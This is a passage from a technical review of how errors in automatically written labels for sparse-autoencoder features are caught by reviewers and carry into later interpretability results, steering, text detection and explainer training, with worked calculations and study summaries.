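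A fair comparison would have both people and models write labels, then have both predict feature activity from all the labels. If human labels did better than model labels with human scorers but worse with model scorers, then scoring by models would underrate human labels for human use. The studies here each cover only part of this design.

### How often people catch a wrong suggestion

Beck and colleagues tested 2,784 crowdworkers on a task with known answers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, which let them control the errors. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

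People judged about two thirds of the figures correctly, compared with 57% for rejecting every figure and 43% for accepting every figure. The review was therefore useful but far from reliable. How often people caught errors depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction, and only 21% of people judged it correctly.

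Paying a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, and neither did starting with three correct or three wrong suggestions. Attitudes towards AI mattered more. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. The researchers measured attitudes for only 1,230 participants.

Half of the participants also had to enter the correct number whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct ones, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Feature review has the same problem if reviewers must write a better label for each one they reject. A tool could instead let them reject a label with one click and leave the rewriting for later.

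Suggestions do not reliably save time either. Schroeder and colleagues found no gain in speed. Rehbein and colleagues (2009) found that suggestions from an automatic system improved annotation quality but did not significantly change how long annotation took. Annotators in that study worked faster when the suggestions were expert annotations with a few planted errors, which suggests that the time saved depends on how good the suggestions are.

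The exact catch rates will not carry over to feature labels, because the crowdworkers had no specialist training and chose between right and wrong, while a feature reviewer judges an open-ended description and can run the model to test it. The ranking of which errors are caught most often probably will carry over. A label that names the wrong word conflicts with the examples on the screen, but one that is too broad or wrong about the feature's effects may fit every example, so the reviewer has to know what else to test. The third premise is therefore most plausible for visible errors, and it is plausible for hidden ones only if the reviewer has evidence that exposes them.

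### Domain experts as reviewers

Specialists are most useful when other people cannot interpret the examples. A feature in a protein model, for instance, may be active on stretches of amino acids that mean nothing to most interpretability researchers.

Biology also has large databases that can serve as an outside reference. *InterPLM* (2024) compared units in a protein language model with Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. It matched 2,548 SAE features per layer to concepts in the database, compared with 46 neurons. Some features pointed to annotations that the database lacked, so a mismatch does not always mean that the feature or its label is wrong.

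Reference annotations are missing for the features where experts would be most valuable. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined models of gene activity in single cells and found no matching annotation for 41% to 55% of the features. Nearly all of these were active together with annotated features, so they are probably not noise. An expert could suggest what they represent, but there would be no existing answer to check the suggestion against.

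Some researchers use a language model in place of an expert. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) uses one as a judge, with a prompt that describes it as an expert pathologist and instructs it to be generous in treating related medical terms as equivalent. This may work well for comparing two descriptions of the same tissue, but the prompt does not give the model a pathologist's training, so it cannot replace a specialist as an independent check.

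Human curation is not always more accurate than automatic extraction. *Self-Driving Datasets* (2026) compared four manually curated databases of molecules with facts that a system called Starling extracted from scientific papers. Where the two disagreed, people decided which was right. They found errors in more than 5% of the molecules reviewed in each database, and more than 19% in one, compared with at most 1.8% for Starling. The reviewers counted a database entry as correct whenever most of Starling's extractions agreed with it, so errors shared by the database and Starling went undetected.

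The study still suggests an efficient way to use experts. If a specialist and an explainer describe each feature independently, a second specialist can focus on the cases where they disagree. Some labels they agree on will still be wrong, so the team should also check a random sample of the labels they agreed on.

### When the gain is worth the time

Review can make a dictionary worse if people change too many good labels. Let e be the share of labels that are wrong, s the share of wrong labels that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of right labels that the reviewer spoils. After review,

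new error rate = e × (1 − s) + (1 − e) × f

The table uses a starting error rate of 15% and, as examples, two of Beck and colleagues' catch rates. It assumes every caught error receives an accurate new label.

| Wrong labels corrected | Error rate if 2% of right labels are spoiled | If 5% are spoiled | If 10% are spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 12.1% | 14.6% | 18.9% |
| 77% | 5.2% | 7.7% | 12.0% |

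A reviewer who catches only the more obvious errors may barely improve accuracy. Review is more likely to make labels worse when most are already correct. If 2% of labels are wrong, a reviewer who corrects 77% of the wrong labels but introduces errors into 5% of the correct ones will raise the error rate to 5.4%.

The cost of each correction also depends on what share of the reviewed labels are wrong. If a reviewer spends one minute per label, earns the $70 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid, and catches 77% of errors, each error found would cost about $10 when 15% of labels are wrong. It would cost about $2.50 among suspicious labels of which 60% are wrong, and about $76 if only 2% are. Rewriting and retesting labels would add to all three figures. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues that focused human work on suspect annotations. They checked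 a model's annotations against human ratings, had people redo the ones that failed, and reported higher accuracy.

The fourth premise is therefore easiest to defend for labels that are likely to be wrong or that someone will rely on for an important decision. Retesting each correction before it replaces the old label takes longer than giving a one-minute verdict, but it keeps most bad corrections out of the dictionary.

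## How a wrong label affects later results

A labelling error propagates when it changes a later result. Suppose an auditor estimates how often a model writes about postponement by counting the passages on which feature 4,117 is active. If the feature's label is wrong, the count stays the same, but the auditor misinterprets it. If the auditor found the feature by searching labels for "postpone", a wrong label could have led them to a different feature, which would change the count itself.

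### Where the label enters the analysis

A wrong label doesn't change results that depend only on the features' activity. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, relies on probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. The researchers labelled a few features only to help readers interpret the tables of probe results, and used Neuronpedia's labels as a cross-check. An error in one of these labels may lead readers to misunderstand the probe results, but it doesn't affect the results themselves.

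Other analyses use the label's text as data, and there an error can change more than the description.

| Use of the label | Example | What a wrong label can change |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a result | Naming the features in a table | How readers understand the result |
| Selecting features | Searching a dictionary for "deception" | Which features the analysis includes |
| Grouping features | Building supernodes for an attribution graph | Which features count as one concept |
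| Summarising | Asking a model what a list of labels has in common | The conclusion itself |

Labels can also serve as reference answers. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), poor original labels accounted for 43.5% of an explainer's apparent errors.

### A search for "deception"

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, 20 of which respond to deception, and an auditor searches the labels for deception. The search finds 70% of the relevant features, but it also returns 0.1% of the other features because their labels match by mistake.

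relevant features found = 20 × 0.7 = 14

wrong matches = 16,364 × 0.001 ≈ 16

The search returns about 30 features, fewer than half of them relevant. A false match rate of 0.1% produces this many wrong matches because irrelevant features outnumber relevant ones by about 800 to 1. With the same rates and the same 20 relevant features in a 262,144-feature dictionary, the search would return about 262 wrong matches. A larger dictionary would probably also contain more features about deception, so wrong matches would make up a smaller share of the results than in this calculation.

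Removing the wrong matches is fairly easy, because the auditor can check 30 features in half an hour at one minute each. The six missing features are harder to find, since nothing in the search results points to them. To look for them without using labels, the auditor could run the model on honest and deceptive versions of the same texts and list the features that are more active on the deceptive ones.

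How much the errors matter depends on what the auditor concludes from the features. If the auditor only wants to know whether the model has any features for deception, 14 real ones are plenty. The errors matter more if the auditor uses the features from the search to monitor a conversation and concludes that no deception feature was active. If the conversation activated exactly one of the 20 relevant features, there is a 30% chance that the search had missed it. If it activated three, and the search missed features independently, the chance that the search had missed all three is 0.3³, or about 3%. Even correctly labelled features can fail in a monitor, as Karne found with Serbian sentences.

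### Forty labels in one graph

Now suppose a researcher explains a model's answer with an attribution graph of 40 features, and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that every label is right is

0.9^40 ≈ 1.5%

The calculated average of four wrong labels per graph depends on two questionable assumptions, so it may not follow that almost every graph is untrustworthy.

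Label errors are often not independent, because the same explainer usually writes all the labels from the same kind of evidence and tends to make the same mistake on similar features. Suppose each graph has about 40 labels and 10% of all labels are wrong. If the errors were spread evenly, each graph would have about four. But if the explainer fails only on graphs about arithmetic, which make up a fifth of all graphs, and gets half of their labels wrong, those graphs have about 20 errors each and the rest have none. Those errors may also fit together, so a wrong explanation can look consistent.

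The other assumption is that every label matters. If the explanation depends on only five of the 40, the chance that all five are right is 0.9^5, or 59%. Grouping features can also help. If a supernode contains five features that should share a meaning, and its name follows the majority of their labels, at least three labels must be wrong to make the name wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is about 0.9%. If the labels share a source of error, the chance could be close to 10%, because they would tend to be wrong together.

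### From labels to ten graphs out of a thousand

Patel and colleagues built a pipeline in which labels pass through several such steps. For each feature in a graph of Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini first wrote a label from five activating examples, the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, and the prompt used to generate the graph.

GPT-5 mini then sorted the features into groups, called supernodes. It proposed groups for the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest in batches of 50, and then merged, renamed or removed groups. It was given the labels, the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens, but not each feature's layer, position in the prompt or connections to other features. A wrong label could therefore put a feature in the wrong group, and GPT-5 mini had little other evidence to correct the error.

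The researchers applied the pipeline to 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 then rated how interesting each graph was, based on the prompt, the predicted word, the supernodes and some of the labels. The researchers used these ratings to choose ten graphs for manual review and found two of them interesting.

The pipeline saves researchers the one to two hours that annotating a graph by hand can take, and it costs about 5 cents for a small graph. But if wrong labels made an interesting graph look dull, that graph would be among the 990 that nobody reviewed.

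The selection can also favour graphs with wrong labels, because one of the judge's criteria is whether the model reaches its answer in an unexpected way. If a Texas feature were labelled "cowboys", the model would appear to go from Dallas to Austin by way of cowboys, and the judge might rate the graph highly. As an invented example, if 10 of the 1,000 graphs show a truly unexpected mechanism, another 50 only seem to because of a wrong label, and the judge cannot tell them apart, then about eight of the ten graphs it passes on will be mislabelled, although only 5% of all graphs had such an error. The eight graphs that the researchers actually set aside may simply have been dull rather than mislabelled.

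One of the two interesting graphs came from the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". The graph contained supernodes about rivers, although the prompt does not mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". This continuation is evidence for the river labels from outside the pipeline, but it does not show that the river features caused the model to choose "Fork".

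### Comparing the groups with human ones

Patel and colleagues also compared their supernodes, or groups of features, with supernodes that people had made for 15 graphs. For both kinds of supernode, a language model labelled each feature and then summarised each group's labels in one description. GPT-5 mini had to use this description to identify which one of ten feature labels belonged to a member of the group and, in a second test, which five of ten passages activated the group's features.

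| Groups | Correct feature label | Correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Made by the pipeline, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Made by the pipeline, 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Chance | 10% | 50% |

The pipeline's advantage on feature labels comes partly from the design of the test. The pipeline groups features with similar labels, so a member's label tends to resemble the group's description. If a label is wrong, the pipeline will put the feature in a group that matches the wrong label, and the feature will still pass. People can group features by their role in the graph even if the labels differ. The passages are a better test because they come from the features' recorded activity, and on that test the pipeline's groups and people's groups scored about the same.

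Neither test shows whether the groups explain the model's answer. To test this, the researchers used 100 prompts like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", half with a state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The pipeline produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two others, the graph contained suitable features but the pipeline did not group them. In the remaining case, the graph contained no suitable features.

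The 97 matches depend on the supernodes' names, so the researchers intervened on the supernodes to check that they mattered. Suppressing the supernode for the state or country lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activity raised it. This is good evidence for one important supernode in each graph, but not for the others. These prompts also have an obvious intermediate step that a language model could predict from the prompt alone.

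The pipeline failed on arithmetic. According to Patel and colleagues, earlier research had shown that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact sum of the last digits and one for the rough size of the result. The researchers ran the pipeline on about 200 addition problems and had a language model classify the names of the resulting 1,885 supernodes. Only 12 names described an arithmetic mechanism, while 1,228 described surface tokens such as particular digits or the plus sign, and 542 were about producing a number.

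Many of these names may be accurate, but they are too coarse to show how the model adds. Someone who relied on them could wrongly conclude that the model merely recognises digits and then produces an answer. The automatic scores did little to reveal this problem. On 20 of the arithmetic graphs, the scorer picked the right feature label 87% of the time and the right passages 70% of the time. Labels here need to distinguish the roles that the explanation depends on, as well as being accurate.

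### Testing group names by intervention

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features without using dictionary labels. For each graph, a language model writes about five short probe prompts on the concepts involved, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The pipeline records where each feature is most active in every prompt, then applies fixed rules to that pattern to name the feature and assign it a role. Features with the same name and role form a supernode.

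One feature was most active on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it could have been a detector for that word. Across the probe prompts, it was active on "is", "the" and "as", most strongly when the next word was "capital". The pipeline named it "Say (capital)". *ADAG* groups components by measured influence instead of by labels.

Birardi and Paulo then tested the names by swapping one entity for another. For instance, to swap Indiana for Minnesota in a prompt about Fort Wayne, they suppressed the groups named after Indiana and its capital and amplified the groups for Minnesota and its capital. If the names are right, the model should change its answer from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. The preprint reports 44,596 such interventions, while their conference abstract reports 45,596.

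Human groups were available only for the Dallas graph. In swaps from each of the other 49 states to Texas, the automatic groups changed the answer to Austin in 40 cases and the human groups for Texas did so in 38, a difference too small to favour either method. The human annotation used only 21 features in five groups, compared with the pipeline's 458 features in eight groups. Random features never produced the right swap. Choosing the features with the most influence in the graph worked in at most six cases, so high influence alone did not identify the features that represented Texas.

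The method worked less well on some other subjects.

| Swap | Successful with named groups | Successful with random features |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books, given a character | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies, given a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First names of painters, given a painting | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The criterion for these success rates was lenient, since a swap counted if it worked with any of seven combinations of groups after a search over steering strengths. For US states, using the city, state and capital groups together succeeded in only 43.1% of cases, even after the search. The random features were also tested several times, although fewer, so the large gap for states and books is still convincing.

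A failed swap can show that a group's name misdescribes its effect. In one test, Birardi and Paulo tried to change the model's answer from the founder of the company behind Windows to Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus. Amplifying the Oculus "company" group made the model produce "Rift", an Oculus product. They suggest that these "company" groups represented product identity more than the company. But a failed swap doesn't always mean the name is wrong, since 287 of the 1,681 state swaps that initially failed succeeded when they changed the steering strength.

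In three of the four subjects, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the named groups did, but did not move the model towards the intended answer. The common test of suppressing a group and checking whether the model loses the right answer therefore gives weak evidence for the group's name, because many kinds of damage have the same effect. A change to the specific answer that the name predicts is much stronger evidence.

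### Choosing features to steer

Someone who wants a model to write about a concept will often search for a feature with a matching label and amplify it. Labels usually describe the inputs that activate a feature, so even an accurate label can lead to a feature that is unsuitable for steering. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), steering with a feature labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms" produced text about other sports.

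*SAEs Are Good for Steering* measured how often a feature is suited to both detecting and producing a concept. The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens it promotes. The output score is how far amplifying the feature raises the highest-ranked of those 20. Most of the tested features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B did not score high on both.

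One feature had a high input score for variants of "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though continuing the phrase "primary school". Another feature promoted "hair" but had an input score of 0, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Anyone relying on labels based only on activating examples would probably have missed the second feature.

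The choice of features affected a published conclusion about steering with SAEs. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, SAEs had performed much worse than several alternatives. The team that introduced the output score reran the benchmark on Gemma 2 9B, first with all its pairs of concepts and features and then only with features whose output score was at least 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
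| SAE features, as reported by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting the model, as reported by AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's original results, but compared with the team's own rerun, the filter raised the score by a factor of only 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filter also removes concepts whose features steer badly, without finding better features for them. The result shows that poor feature selection caused part of the shortfall, and that asking the model to write about the concept still works better than steering.

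Some researchers skip labels and choose features whose activity correlates with the behaviour they want. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) argues that this approach is more widely useful than describing features in words. The approach removes the risk of a wrong label, but correlated activity is not evidence of a feature's effect. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents looked for a feature that would make a model answer in Portuguese. Three agents found one that worked. Four others chose features that had correlated activity but no effect on any of six test prompts. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* also found that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best to steer.

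Even a steering test can confirm a label too broadly if it uses only one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3 1.7B whose strongest examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature at a moderate strength replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at the highest strength the disclaimer disappeared entirely. Less than half of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. Suppressing a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result, replacing the disclaimer with a collective "we".

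Such switches may be uncommon. A search through 50 features in the Qwen model found no other coherent case, although the text had often already deteriorated at the strengths where a switch might have appeared. Anyone who relies on a label for steering should therefore test the feature at the strength they plan to use.

Steering several features at once can also damage a model's output in ways that no one would expect from the labels. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features in the Qwen model, with labels about the philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers, and wonder or the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three replaced much of the content with placeholders. An auditor who switched off all 30 features from the "deception" search could cause similar damage, and more than half of those features would have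 nothing to do with deception.

### Labels in data analysis

SAE features can also help describe large collections of text. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) pass each document through Llama 3.3 70B and record the highest activation of each of 65,536 features, about 61,500 of which already had labels. They then use these profiles to compare, search and group documents, using the labels differently in each task.

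To compare two collections of documents, the researchers count how often features are active in each and look for the largest differences. These counts do not depend on labels. A language model then turns the labels of the top features into at most ten hypotheses about how the collections differ, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong hypothesis. The researchers therefore write new labels for the top 200 features before this step. Once the hypotheses are written, a judge model reads the documents themselves and checks how often each proposed property occurs.

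This method showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than other leading models, by 20 percentage points. The finding does not depend on the label being right, because the judge counted this behaviour in the responses. The check is less useful when a wrong label hides a real difference, because that difference never becomes a hypothesis for the judge to check.

A search for surprising correlations favours labelling errors, as Patel and colleagues' judge did. Jiang and colleagues look for pairs of features that often occur together but have dissimilar labels, which removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". If the pet feature were wrongly labelled "family photographs", the pair would pass the filter and look like a discovery. The researchers tested their pairs by writing new labels for both features, having a judge mark where each labelled property occurred, and recalculating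 the correlation. The pairs generally held up better than those from two other methods.

Reading the text behind feature labels can prevent a wrong conclusion. In data used to train the language model Tulu 3, features about mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the questions occurred together with features about "hope" in the answers. The examples showed that many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", though the labels alone might have suggested that the pattern concerned emotion. The researchers wrote new prompts and confirmed that Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, even in some answers about programming. This last finding is based on the model's behaviour, so it would hold whatever the features were called.

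Labels affect retrieval most directly, because the system selects features by comparing their labels with the user's query. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", it can select a feature whose label describes this behavior and return text that repeats itself. If the feature had an unrelated label, the system would probably not select it. When Jiang and colleagues had a model relabel every feature using two large text collections, retrieval improved on data similar to those collections.

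The closest available evidence on how better labels affect a later result comes from a test of search quality, but a language model wrote the new labels, not people. No study seems to have measured how an existing research conclusion changes when people correct the labels behind it. *BehaviorBox* uses hand corrections to protect its comparison of language models from wrong labels, but these corrections do not show how much the uncorrected labels would have altered the comparison.

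### Labels in text detectors

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses labels both to build a classifier and to explain its decisions. The classifier detects AI-written text from the activity of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. Each label gets an automatic score, and the strictest classifiers in the main comparison use only features whose labels score above 0.7. Users can see the labels of the features that contributed most to each decision.

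Once the features have been selected, a wrong label cannot change the classifier's decision, but it can make the explanation wrong. This matters when a teacher or editor uses the explanation to challenge someone's work. In an informal check with exact search patterns, the researchers found that about half of the labels they tested were almost perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. In their hypothetical example, a feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If the label mentions only "Tom", a writer who uses the name without "Hello" before it would wrongly expect it to count against them.

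Labels can still affect decisions through the selection step, because a useful feature with a bad label may score below the 0.7 cutoff and be removed. On one test set, the filter reduced the share of AI-written texts caught by one detector, set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts, from 81.8% to 61.3%. A detector whose SAEs were trained further on the relevant kind of text caught 89.1% without the filter and 89.2% with it. The first detector's loss need not come from wrong labels, since the filter also removes features that no short label could describe.

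To check the explanations, the researchers gave a language model the label of each important feature and asked it to remove only that property from the text. They then compared the change in the detector's score with the contribution they had calculated for the feature. With the filter, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.81 for peer reviews, but only 0.41 to 0.62 for a more varied collection of texts. Without the filter, every correlation was lower.

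Rewriting an input to remove the property named in a label tests the whole path from the label to the decision. If the label names the wrong property, removing that property should leave the feature active and have little effect on the decision. The test can also be wrong, because a rewrite can change other properties too. In the varied collection, the effect went in the wrong direction for 19% to 40% of the filtered features, depending on the detector. A label that scores well at predicting a feature's activity is therefore not guaranteed to explain a particular decision.

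Dugan and colleagues also rank features by how much the detector's score changes when they switch each one off. One of the strongest signs of a review by GPT-4o was a feature labelled as double colons after bold section headings, which was active in 54,293 AI-written reviews and only 11 human ones. A person auditing the detector should check the labels of influential features like this one before those of features that rarely affect a decision, and can then decide whether a formatting habit is a fair reason to flag a text.

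### Which labels to check first

A reviewer with limited time should start with the labels whose errors would do the most damage to the result:

priority = chance that the label is wrong × chance that the conclusion changes if it is wrong

The following invented figures are for a graph that explains how a model gets from Dallas to Austin.

| Label | Chance that it is wrong | Chance that the conclusion changes | Priority |
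|---|---|---|---|
| "Say a capital" | 15% | 60% | 9% |
| "Texas" | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| "City names" | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| "Commas in lists" | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |

The least reliable label, "Commas in lists", is reviewed last because the explanation barely depends on it. Someone reviewing a whole dictionary would start with that label, because they want to find as many errors as possible.

The ranking can make a large difference. Suppose again that each label has a 10% chance of being wrong and that the conclusion depends on five of 40 labels. A reviewer who corrects three quarters of the errors among those five, without introducing new ones, raises the chance that all five are right from 59% to 88%. Checking the other 35 would not raise that chance.

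Automatic scores and disagreements between explainers give a rough idea of which labels may be wrong. To find out which labels the conclusion depends on, the reviewer can hide one at a time and repeat the steps that use it. At Patel and colleagues' price of about 5 cents for a small graph, doing this for 40 labels would cost about $2. The reviewer should also repeat the analysis a few times with all the labels in place, because a language model may group the same features differently each time. Labels that share an error should be hidden together, because if only one is hidden, the others can still lead to the same wrong conclusion.

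If the result depends on the features' activity, the reviewer can switch off each feature and measure the change, as Dugan and colleagues did. The reviewer has to measure the specific effect that the explanation claims. Birardi and Paulo's most influential features rarely changed the answer to Austin, so a feature's total influence in a graph is a poor guide to whether an explanation about Texas depends on it.

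The reviewer should then check the most important labels by intervention, writing down the expected result beforehand. For "Texas", the reviewer could predict that features for California will change the answer to Sacramento, as in Lin's test. Any random features used for comparison should match the tested ones in number and layer. If a label describes inputs, the reviewer can rewrite the input text instead, as Dugan and colleagues did.

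This order of review covers only features already in the analysis, so it would never reach the six relevant features that the "deception" search missed. The auditor should therefore reserve some time for the comparison of honest and deceptive texts, which does not depend on labels.

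## Wrong labels as training data and reference answers

Researchers need thousands of labeled features to train a language model to label features straight from their directions, and these labels often come from Neuronpedia. They hold back some of the labels as reference answers and check how closely the trained model's output matches them. If a label is wrong, the model may learn the mistake in training, or researchers may count a correct answer as wrong in the test.

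An explainer's score falls when its right answers are marked wrong, and rises when it has learned the same mistakes that appear in the reference labels, because repeating those mistakes earns full marks. Suppose a test has 1,000 features, 200 of which have a wrong reference label. Explainer A learned from labels with scattered errors, and explainer B learned from labels that tend to contain the same kind of error.

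| Result (invented figures) | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the reference is right | 720 | 720 |
| Right, but the reference is wrong | 120 | 20 |
| Repeats the reference's mistake | 10 | 140 |
| True accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Score against the references | 73% | 86% |

B wins the test by 13 points, although A is right more often.

### What an explainer learns from flawed labels

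Scattered errors in training labels seem to do limited harm. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) trained small adapters that transform a feature's direction and insert it into a prompt in place of a word. The unchanged language model then completes the prompt with a label. For Llama 3.3 70B, the training labels came from Goodfire, an interpretability company. On features left out of training, 67% to 70% of the texts written from the adapters' labels activated the feature, compared with 50% for Goodfire's own labels.

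Part of this gap came from having more labels to choose from. Each adapter produced six candidates per feature, and the researchers kept the one that scored best in a first round. When they added five paraphrases to each Goodfire label and chose among those, the figure rose from 50% to 60%. On Gemma 2 9B, the best adapter only matched the paraphrased labels, at 39%.

Pepper and colleagues compare the adapter to a line fitted through noisy data, which can be closer to the truth than the individual points. Their clearest example is a feature labeled "The assistant should complete a code snippet", a label it shares with 50 other features. Only 2% of texts written from that label activated the feature, compared with 100% of texts written from the adapter's label, which was about event listeners and callback functions in code. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, but there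 were others like it.

Errors that follow a pattern are different, because an explainer learns the pattern during training. When Pepper and colleagues converted the training labels to capital letters, the adapter also wrote in capitals whenever they inserted the feature's direction weakly. When they inserted no feature at all, the adapter trained on Goodfire's labels still produced the label "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives", because it had learned what a typical label looks like. If most labels in a collection are too broad, or describe only inputs, an explainer trained on them will probably learn to write labels with the same fault.

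The training stages of *SAEExplainer* fit this explanation. In the first stage, the explainer only learned to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then described one feature as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from that label strongly activated the feature. Two more rounds of training rewarded labels for activating the feature they described. After those rounds, the label was about building and commissioning ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, and every text written from it strongly activated the feature. The first label may have been too broad because Neuronpedia's labels were too broad, or because the explainer still had little skill.

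*Activation Oracles* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about activations, turned about 45,000 automatic labels into 180,000 yes-or-no questions. Experiments with these questions and other SAE data gave mixed results, so the final training data included none of it. Label errors are only one possible reason for the mixed results.

### Training a model to explain itself

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests whether a model can learn to describe its own internal workings better than another model can. For the feature experiments, the researchers used dictionaries of about 131,000 features per layer for Llama 3.1 8B, with labels from Neuronpedia. They held out 50 features from each of 31 layers for testing, 1,550 in all.

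To train an explainer, researchers insert a feature's direction into the explainer's input where a word would normally go, and ask a question such as what the feature means at layer 9. Training then adjusts the explainer to make the Neuronpedia label a more probable answer, whether the label is true or false.

For the test, GPT-4.1 mini compared the explainer's output with the Neuronpedia label and rated the match from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the rating to a scale from 0 to 1. The judge received no activating examples, so it could not check whether the Neuronpedia label was correct. The researchers also ran a simulation test, which measures how well a label predicts the feature's recorded activity. The table gives both results, multiplied by 100.

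| Source of the label | Match with reference | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained | 77.1 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| The reference labels themselves | 100 | 43.3 |

The reference labels score 100 in the matching test by definition, so an explainer that writes a better label than the reference can only lose points. Simulation scores have no such limit, and the trained Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher on simulation than the labels it had learned from. A second version, in which fewer of the model's parameters were trained, scored 45.6. The researchers attribute this to noise in the reference labels, the same explanation that Pepper and colleagues give.

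The lead is only about two points, and the simulation is not fully independent of the labels, because the researchers also trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels. The simulator may therefore predict best from labels written in Neuronpedia's usual style. The ranking also depends on the test, since the Instruct version of Llama had the table's highest match with the references but did slightly worse than they did in simulation.

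The study's main finding depends less on the labels being correct. Llama 3.1 8B explained its own features better than Qwen3 8B did on both tests. The gap was wider for complete activations, which have no reference labels. Llama's simulation score there was 49.7 and Qwen's was 21.1.

### The outputs that scored zero

The researchers then inspected 100 outputs that the judge had scored zero and looked for the cause of each apparent failure.

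| Cause | Share of the 100 outputs |
|---|---|
| Noisy, ambiguous or incorrect reference label | 43.5% |
| Mistake by the judge | 11% |
| Feature active too rarely to describe well (on less than 0.001% of tokens) | 18% |
| Other error by the explainer | 27% |

One of these features activates on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia's label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The explainer's answer, "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", was right, but it scored zero because the judge correctly found that it had nothing in common with Neuronpedia's label.

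The researchers conclude that only about 27% of the zeros were genuine, unexplained errors by the explainer. That figure understates the explainer's errors because it excludes wrong labels for rare features, which the researchers also class as explainer errors. Including them brings the explainer's share to 45%.

The 43.5% is a share of apparent failures, so it is weak evidence of how many labels are wrong overall. The explainer averaged about 76 out of 100, so at most 24% of its outputs scored zero. If 43.5% of those had a poor reference label, features with such labels make up at most about 10% of the test set. The true error rate could be higher, since nobody inspected the outputs that scored above zero. Some of those may have matched a wrong label because the explainer had learned the same mistake. With only 100 cases, the 43.5% is also uncertain, with a range of roughly 34% to 53%.

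An earlier check of the judge could not have revealed this problem, because the person doing the check worked from the same reference labels and had no reason to question them. That person compared 100 pairs of outputs, each shown with its reference label, and chose the better one in each pair. The person and the judge agreed exactly in 64 cases and chose opposite outputs in three. With partial credit for near misses, agreement was 81%, which shows that the judge compares labels reasonably well.

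### Filtering the labels before training

Meng and colleagues, who published *SAEVerbalizer* in August 2026, checked their labels before using them. They first inspected by hand 200 random features from a dictionary of 262,144 for layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155, or 77.5%, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23, or 11.5% of the whole sample, and inaccurate for 22.

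They then had a language model, Qwen3 30B, filter the labels in two stages:

1. The filter reads up to 12 activating examples. It rates how consistent they are and how specific the label is, each from 1 to 5, and decides which examples the label fits. A feature passes with two ratings of at least 3 and a label that fits 75% of the examples.
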